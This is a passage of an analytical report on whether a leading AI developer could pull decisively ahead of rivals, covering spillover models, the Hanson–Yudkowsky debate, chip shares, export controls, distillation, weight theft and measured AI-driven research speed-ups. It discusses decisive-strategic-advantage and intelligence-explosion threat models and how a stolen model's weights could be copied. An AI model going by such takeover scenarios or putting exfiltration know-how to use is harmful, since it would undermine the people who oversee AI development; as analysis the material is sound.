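Suppose the leader's research multiplies its ability by four each year and the follower's research multiplies its ability by two. On the logarithmic scale, g₁ is 1.39, g₂ is 0.69, and the difference is 0.69. Suppose *d* is also 0.69, so that spillover alone would halve the gap in a year. With both teams doing research, the gap settles at 1, which means the leader is about 2.7 times as able as the follower. If the teams start level, the ratio is 1.6 after one year and 2.1 after two. Without spillover, it would double every year and reach 32 after five.

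Once the gap has settled, the follower also improves fourfold a year and stays about 8.7 months behind. On the logarithmic scale, half of its improvement comes from its own research and half from what it learns.

Suppose AI researchers make some of these rates ten times as high. Growth of fourfold a year would then become about a millionfold a year.

| What becomes ten times as fast | Settled gap *x* | Ratio | Delay |
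|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.7 | 8.7 months |
| The leader's research only | 19 | About 180 million | 16 months |
| Both teams' research, but not spillover | 10 | About 22,000 | 8.7 months |
| The leader's research and spillover | 1.9 | 6.7 | 50 days |
| Both teams' research and spillover | 1 | 2.7 | 26 days |

When only the leader speeds up, the ratio is about 48 after three months and 22,000 after a year, but the delay never quite doubles. In this model the delay settles at (1 − g₂/g₁)/d, which is always less than 1/d, or about 17 months here, however fast the leader's research becomes. The ratio can therefore change enormously while the delay in months looks stable.

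Spillover from the leader affects the ratio more than the follower's own research does. If both teams get AI researchers but the follower learns from the leader no faster than before, the ratio becomes enormous. If that learning keeps pace with the leader's research, the ratio stays below seven even when the follower's own research has not sped up. AI might well make learning faster, since a follower could set thousands of copies to work on reproducing a published result. But those copies could not speed up the departure of an employee who knows an unpublished result, and a leader that used its best AI only in-house would slow the follower's learning.

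Hanson's answer about emulations fits the last row, in which everyone gets the faster minds and nobody moves ahead. In Yudkowsky's windowless basement scenario, spillover is close to zero and the gap never stabilizes, so it is more extreme than the second row.

The model leaves out a great deal. Its growth rates are constant, but if the leader's research kept accelerating, the gap would never settle unless spillover accelerated too. The leader learns nothing from the follower, and there are no other teams. Ability is a single number with no upper limit. Neither team runs out of computing power or uses its earnings to buy more. Learning is gradual in the model, but in reality a single theft or published paper can close much of a gap at once. The follower benefits from everything the leader reveals, though a real follower may need a capable AI of its own to use that information.

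### Hanson's list of factors

In November 2008, Hanson had considered these influences without the mathematics. He imagined several firms developing the next version of a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and asked by how much the best would beat the second best, the average and the worst. His list in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection has fifteen factors, some of which he added after Yudkowsky commented.

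Several factors widen the gap between firms by giving one better results than another. Firms may have unequal resources, or one may find something valuable that is easy to seize and defend. Quality may depend on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Past wins may help a firm win again, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. Small differences in quality may produce large differences in sales, or customers may all prefer to use the same product.

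Other factors narrow the gap, mostly by spreading the winner's gains. Information leaks let other firms copy the best one, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use, unless legal barriers prevent the sharing. When firms buy parts from or own shares in one another, some of the winner's gains go to the losers. Competition authorities may stop a few firms from winning too much, and firms that serve different niches may all survive. In the model above, leaks and shared standards raise *d*, while unequal resources and cumulative advantage raise the leader's growth rate relative to the follower's.

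Yudkowsky agreed with the list and suggested additions. Competitors with more varied designs would have more varied results and might find it harder to share standards. Competitors would share information more willingly if they wanted the same things, and less willingly if they were racing for a single great prize. The most important addition was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own resources. He thought recursivity, varied designs and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Douglas Engelbart's team had not.

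The list includes neither silicon nor editable code, as one would expect if every competitor has them. But editable code would do much to make an AI recursive, because a better algorithm can go straight into the system that found it. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that make tools. The growth equation makes the idea more precise. Recursivity is strong if better software greatly increases how much research a team can do, and weak if people still have to do most of the research.

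### Engelbart's team and UberTool

Engelbart's team, which built tools to help it build better tools, is the closest thing to a trial of recursive self-improvement without AI. Hanson thought computer tools allowed tighter loops of self-improvement than most technologies, yet the team's tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He doubted that a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because Engelbart would still have lacked the many small insights that make them work.

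One possible reason, suggested by the growth equation, is that Engelbart had only a few researchers, all of them human. This was close to the case of a fixed workforce, in which progress slows as ideas get harder to find. The team also showed its best work in public, where others could copy it. Yudkowsky thought AI projects with conflicting aims would be less willing to share their discoveries than Engelbart had been to share the mouse with other scientists. Weak recursivity and rapid copying were both present, so the example cannot show which mattered more.

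Hanson's imaginary company UberTool is secretive, which in the model would set spillover to zero. Even a slightly faster growth rate would then produce an ever wider gap. But a secretive company may also lose access to outsiders' discoveries, because they have less reason to share with it. To get ahead, it must improve faster by itself than everyone else does together.

Yudkowsky set a very high standard for believing that a company could do this. Its invention would have to be in the same class as animal brains or human brains, and he thought even an invention comparable to farming would not be enough. An AI able to do research might meet that standard, because the company's tools would then be researchers. A better text editor could make each member of Engelbart's team somewhat faster, but it could not add members to the team. Software that makes an AI researcher twice as efficient does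 add members, because the same chips can then run twice as many researchers.

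## What rivals can obtain: chips, methods and models

Any number of teams can use the same algorithm at once, but a chip running one team's AI researchers is not available to other teams. Every team has silicon, as Hanson wrote, but some have far more than others.

### Who has the chips

The research group Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into a common unit, the Nvidia H100. It divides the number of simple operations a chip can do each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI explains this method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. The unit measures peak speed, so it overstates what a company gets from chips that spend much of their time waiting for data.

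Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google alone had about a quarter of the total, with some 3.8 million chips of its own design and 1.3 million graphics chips. Microsoft came second, with the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, and Oracle had the equivalent of just over a million.

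According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Google therefore rents chips to a direct competitor of its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hanson's argument about opportunity cost predicts this kind of trade, since Google gives up the rent Anthropic would have paid for any chip it keeps for itself.

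At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. A laboratory with enough money can therefore increase its computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by outbidding other kinds of customer. But the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how many chips the world makes, and one laboratory's purchases would more often leave fewer chips for another.

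Chips are already scarce. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, said chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing because new capacity takes years to build. But Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing power has still multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022.

### Chips and export controls

Countries have very unequal shares of AI computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone, which is possible because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States had acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power,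 so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The report attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure may leave out chips that reached China through other buyers.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence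 for its advanced chips if it provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

Other chips get into China illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up there. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

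The mismatch alone proves little, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is harder to explain because Nanos and colleagues know of only one kind of server that costs that much. They also note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

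Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effects of different policies. Under looser controls, Chinese firms could rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under tighter controls, the United States would also stop smuggling and withdraw export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. For each policy, the table shows the ratio of American computing power to the computing power Chinese firms could use.

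| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few of its own chips | 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, controls would matter most if China's own chip industry did badly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If they are right, the seventeenfold gap is less likely, because the tighter controls needed to produce it would also help Chinese chipmakers.

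Rhodium Group traces this dispute to a disagreement much like Hanson and Yudkowsky's. Anthropic and its allies think AI that builds its own successors could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so the United States should use its lead in chips while it can. Huang's side regards such AI as one more step in ordinary progress. On either view, all teams have the advantage of running AI on silicon, but some have more chips than others, and a team that is short of chips can't catch up by learning how others use theirs.

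### Can one AI use what another has learned?

Methods have no such physical limit, but in December 2008 Yudkowsky expected them to stay with whoever developed them, because knowledge is hard to transfer between AIs. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he asked the reader to imagine two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Passing knowledge directly from one to the other would be hard even if they ran the same source code, and much harder if they had different designs. He also observed that people writing AI programs at the time did not buy ready-made knowledge for them, but gave each program some examples and let it do its own learning.

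Yudkowsky thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. General insights would be easier to share, but an AI can use one only if it understands what an algorithm is for and how to add it to its own design, and an AI that understands this can already do AI research. So trade in insights would spread the gains only if many AIs reached that level before any AI took off. He concluded that an AI would probably keep its improvements, and the further gains that build on them, to itself.

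Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins* that nearly every new technology starts in many forms and then settles into one that later looks obvious. Hardly anyone now remembers alternatives such as steam-powered cars or mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He thought AI projects had incompatible designs because visionaries like to go their own way, while sellers of commercial software try much harder to follow standards. He expected groups that shared enough standards to pool their improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

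Leading models now have similar designs, as Hanson expected, but more importantly, they all read and write human language and computer code. Yudkowsky thought AIs would need a special language to share knowledge, and language models already have one. One company's model can write a proof or program that another company's model can read and use. Scaffolds transfer easily between models for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold their Darwin Gödel Machine developed with one language model also improved the performance of others.

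Yudkowsky also remarked that the cheaper computing gets, the easier it is to share data and let each AI learn from it separately. He meant this as a reason to expect little trade in finished knowledge, but sharing data also lets rivals get around the barrier he described. A team doesn't need to decode another model's concept of an apple if it can train its own model on thousands of texts the other has written about apples.

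Secrecy is now a bigger obstacle than incompatible designs. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Even so, a method may not stay secret for long once its results are public. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025, about six weeks after the full version of o1 came out, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published a description of how to train such a model. Rivals who know that an approach works also know where to look, and they already have models similar enough to try it on. However, OpenAI said soon afterwards that DeepSeek might have trained on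 the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not show how quickly a rival can reproduce a method independently. Outsiders would also get no such hint from an advance that a laboratory used only for its own research.

### How a finished model reaches rivals

The simplest way for a rival to get a model is to download it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, another team can load the file onto its own chips and have a working copy the same day. The team can then train the model further, put it in a different scaffold or study its workings, without paying for the original training. But the file does not contain the training data, the training code or any record of failed experiments. A team with only the weights can adapt the current generation much more easily than produce the next one.

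The team also needs chips to run the model, but the model's developer doesn't have to own them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Export controls therefore limit what a Chinese laboratory can train and run more than they limit who can use the models it publishes.

If the weights are private, a rival can still learn from what the model writes. Distillation works roughly as follows.

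1. The rival collects a large number of questions or tasks in the areas where it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the leading model through the same paid service that ordinary customers use.
3. It keeps the answers, along with any reasoning the model shows, and discards those that fail a check, such as programs that don't run.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

In their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers tested how much this transfers by training an open-weight model with 32 billion weights in two ways. When it learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When it learned from 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had produced, it scored 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%. Copying a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked much better than trial and error.

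DeepSeek's researchers also thought that surpassing the best existing models would probably still require a stronger base model and more trial-and-error training. A student model that learns only from a teacher model's answers usually stays somewhat behind the teacher. It also learns nothing about how the teacher's developer will build the next model, and little about subjects the rival didn't ask about.

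In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 word pieces, an illustrative assumption, the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace a model's original training on text, but it can improve a model that has already had that training, often in the skills that are most expensive to develop.

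*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was saying its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and was urging the American government to tighten export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the controls, so it has an interest in stressing how much they owe to copying. In its statement on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering an existing advantage. American officials have also warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026).

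Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that isn't in a model's weights and that a laboratory can't get by questioning the model. They know which promising ideas failed, how to keep a very large training run from breaking down, and which small experiments predict the results of large ones. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it went on to compete with OpenAI for the best model. But employees can't lawfully take data, code or weights with them, and no one person is likely to know everything that goes into a leading model. Their knowledge also goes out of date, and faster when research speeds up.

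A rival can steal the model itself, even if its developer has never released it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could send in a little over two hours. The thief would have all the model's capabilities, but would still need chips to run many copies of it. While the owner improved its version, the stolen copy would stay the same unless the thief had people or AI able to develop it further.

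The leading laboratory has a good deal of control over some of these losses. It can keep its weights private, hide its models' reasoning, watch for suspicious accounts or refuse to sell its best model, and each of these steps lowers the spillover term in the growth model. It has much less control over what its former employees remember.

### How far behind the rivals are

A common way to measure a lag is to count the time between the leading model first reaching a certain score and a rival's model matching it. Epoch AI used this method with its Capabilities Index and reported in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The much longer Chinese lag is odd, because many of the best open-weight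 models are Chinese. Such averages evidently depend a good deal on which models and dates are included.

Other reports from 2026 differ even more. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a Stanford University study that found China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". In November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

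Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *US vs China*, a web page that draws on Stanford's figures, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. This figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters may see little difference between two models on everyday questions even if only one can finish a long programming project. The gap also can't be converted into time, since 2.7 points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. The page contrasts this figure with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, but those probably came from written tests rather than votes, so the gap may have narrowed by less than the difference between the figures.

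Rivals are probably further behind than measured lags suggest, for two reasons. Researchers can test only the models that companies release, and the leader may be holding a better one back. Distillation may also improve a rival's model more on familiar kinds of test than on unfamiliar work.

Even so, Chinese laboratories seem to be less far behind in models than in chips. According to Epoch AI's October figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. At Emberson's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a sevenfold increase takes about twenty months. If models depended only on the number of chips in a country, China's would be about twenty months behind, but most estimates of the gap are nine months or less. The most likely explanation is that Chinese laboratories can obtain methods and models from abroad much more easily than chips.

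Comparing single companies gives much the same answer as comparing national totals. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power concentrated in a single project is what counts. By its somewhat old figures, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%, and a gap of five to ten times is equivalent to 16 to 23 months of growth. A better objection to national totals is that they could mislead because American laboratories use a large part of their chips to serve customers, which does little to improve the next model. The AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind, which may have been slightly too optimistic about China.

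### Earlier races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long such lags usually last, to help judge whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. His examples of past races included nuclear weapons, satellites and human spaceflight. The table gives the dates for four of them and shows that the length of a lag depends on what counts as catching up, a difficulty that also affects comparisons of AI models.

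| Technology | First success | Rival's first version | Rival's full equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (four years) | The same test |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (nine months), with a more limited design | November 1955 (three years) |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 (four months) | The same launch |
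| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 (three weeks), without reaching orbit | February 1962 (ten months) |

The lags between AI laboratories are within this range, towards the shorter end. Bostrom argued that a lag is long or short only relative to the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second begins, even if the second is only a few months behind. If it takes decades, several projects will be in transition at the same time. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

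A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the online discussion that followed the live debate, reported Hanson's view that the secrecy of the American atomic bomb project was a wartime anomaly, and that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. The commenter replied that even a delay like the four years between the American and Soviet tests would be "a long, long time" for a local intelligence explosion. The commenter acknowledged that software is easier to steal than a bomb, but thought the point still held.

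Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The Soviet Union still didn't test it until 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium. A rival that steals an AI training method may face a similar delay if it lacks the chips to use the method. But a rival that steals a model's weights has the equivalent of a finished bomb, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its owner needed to train it.

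The American monopoly on the bomb didn't compound either, since owning one atomic bomb does not make it much easier to design the next. In its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States built more and better bombs but did not gain a faster way of doing physics. Four years as the only owner of AI that does research would be worth much more, because the AI could help design its successor.

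A lag of several months seems short at the present pace, because it usually just means that the second-best laboratory's customers wait a while for something the best one already sells. If AI research progressed ten times as fast and the lag stayed at nine months, the follower would be behind by seven and a half years of progress at today's pace, about the distance between GPT-2, released in 2019, and the models of 2026.

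The lag might not stay at nine months, because AI would also speed up some kinds of copying, including distillation, though a new chip factory would still take years to build. Rivals would also have to wait for the leader to release each model before they could distill it. If the leader waited three months, and progress were ten times as fast as it is now, the model would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

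## What depends on already having capable AI researchers

While a laboratory keeps a new model to itself, it can use that model to help develop the next one. How much it gains depends on how much of the research AI can do, and how long the gain lasts depends on how soon someone else has an equally good AI.

### The research loop

Model development is a loop. Someone decides what to work on, thinks of a change, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. The best changes go into the next large training run, and the resulting model helps with the next round. AI now contributes to every step, but much more to some than to others.

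People still make nearly all the decisions about the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by type of research work. Output of every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. People also decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

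AI has begun to contribute ideas. For a second report, in November, OpenAI interviewed its researchers about where recent ideas had come from. They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Still, one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

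Agents do the most work in the middle of the loop, where they write code and monitor and fix experiments. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

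But experiments also need chips. OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

AI has also improved training and chips directly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. A person must supply the program and a way of scoring it. Gemini proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, keeping the better ones as starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time.

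AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by scheduling jobs better, and it simplified a circuit in a coming generation of the company's AI chips. Gains of this size are valuable to a company of Google's size, but a feedback loop that returns 1% a round will not produce runaway improvement. The saving in labour was larger, because AlphaEvolve took days to tune such an operation and engineers had taken weeks. Improvements to a chip's design bring no benefit until the chip is manufactured.

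### How good the AI is at research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% success rate on it. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

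The models did worse on tasks where the answer can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is a fairly ordinary task for METR's own researchers. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that much of their recent progress comes from trial-and-error training, which works best when a program can mark each attempt.

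Choosing experiments lies between coding and open-ended judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so better programming skills would not raise a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

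If that result carries over to real projects, a laboratory whose AI picks experiments 2.3 times as well in effect has more chips for research. But the result comes from only eight tasks, and someone else had chosen the question for each one.

Judging which questions are worth answering seems harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the model had some ability to judge proposals, but not much. Researchers' preferences are also an uncertain guide to which project would have worked out.

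OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do on the tasks its researchers actually give them. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

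An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes this kind of gap as evidence that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tidy benchmarks. At a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores. That was 133 times the estimate of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the estimate of about nine minutes from Google's.

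The criticism is fair, since research consists mostly of untidy tasks. But researchers sometimes give an agent a job that no one could do, and they give it harder jobs as it improves, so a low success rate doesn't mean the agent is of little use. An agent that fails half the time can still save a day's work if its failures waste little time and are easy to spot.

### More code and faster research

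In the first half of 2025, METR ran an early randomised trial of how AI affects working programmers' speed. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but in February 2026 it called the new data unreliable (METR 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

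The trial's lesson about self-assessment has held up better than its result about speed. Most later figures depend on what people believe about their own work, or count something easier to measure than research. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) also ran a survey with separate questions about speed and the value of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's count of the code its staff had merged. The last figure in the table is an informal self-report by Anthropic staff, which Cotra (2026) quotes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

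| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on tasks done with a coding agent, seven METR staff | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Self-reported value of work, METR survey | Spring 2026 | Median of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Self-reported speed, METR survey | Spring 2026 | Median of 3 times |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | April–June 2026 | 8 times |
| Agents' running time at OpenAI for each day of human work | August 2026 | 3.1 working days |
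| Self-reported speed-up of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

None of these measures the speed of research. An agent that runs for three working days may produce three days' worth of results or none. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading OpenAI's figure as three extra researchers. By October, agents were running for 5.7 working days per researcher.

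The amount of code written is a closer measure of research output, but still a rough one. If every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. More likely, researchers write more code because it has become easier to write, including code they would once have done without. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old and tried several economic models, all of which gave a speed-up of more than two for each researcher. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

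Self-reports have a similar problem. Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that people may be counting low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

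OpenAI asked a more revealing question by offering 101 people a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of ten would accept six people plus the agents, it must think the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much less than twelve times, and within the range for value in METR's survey.

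### Anthropic's pace of progress

The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

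METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

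The argument has serious weaknesses. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the index covers well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore differ little on the size of the speedup.

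Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

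Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times to allow for uncertainty, which implies four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra settles on about ten times as much labour, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the factor of twelve that Anthropic's staff report.

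The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. If half the old progress came from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 1.4 times would require algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour to rise only about 3.2 times. That rise would fit METR's survey as well as a tenfold rise fits the figures from Anthropic's staff.

Taken by itself, Anthropic's index of automation suggests that AI speeds up research only modestly. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by the time the work would take humans. By Amdahl's law, doing that 26% instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If they are right, much of the benefit must come from AI's help with work that people still lead. They now expect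 that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers that it would choose over the best human team working without AI.

### A step or a steeper slope

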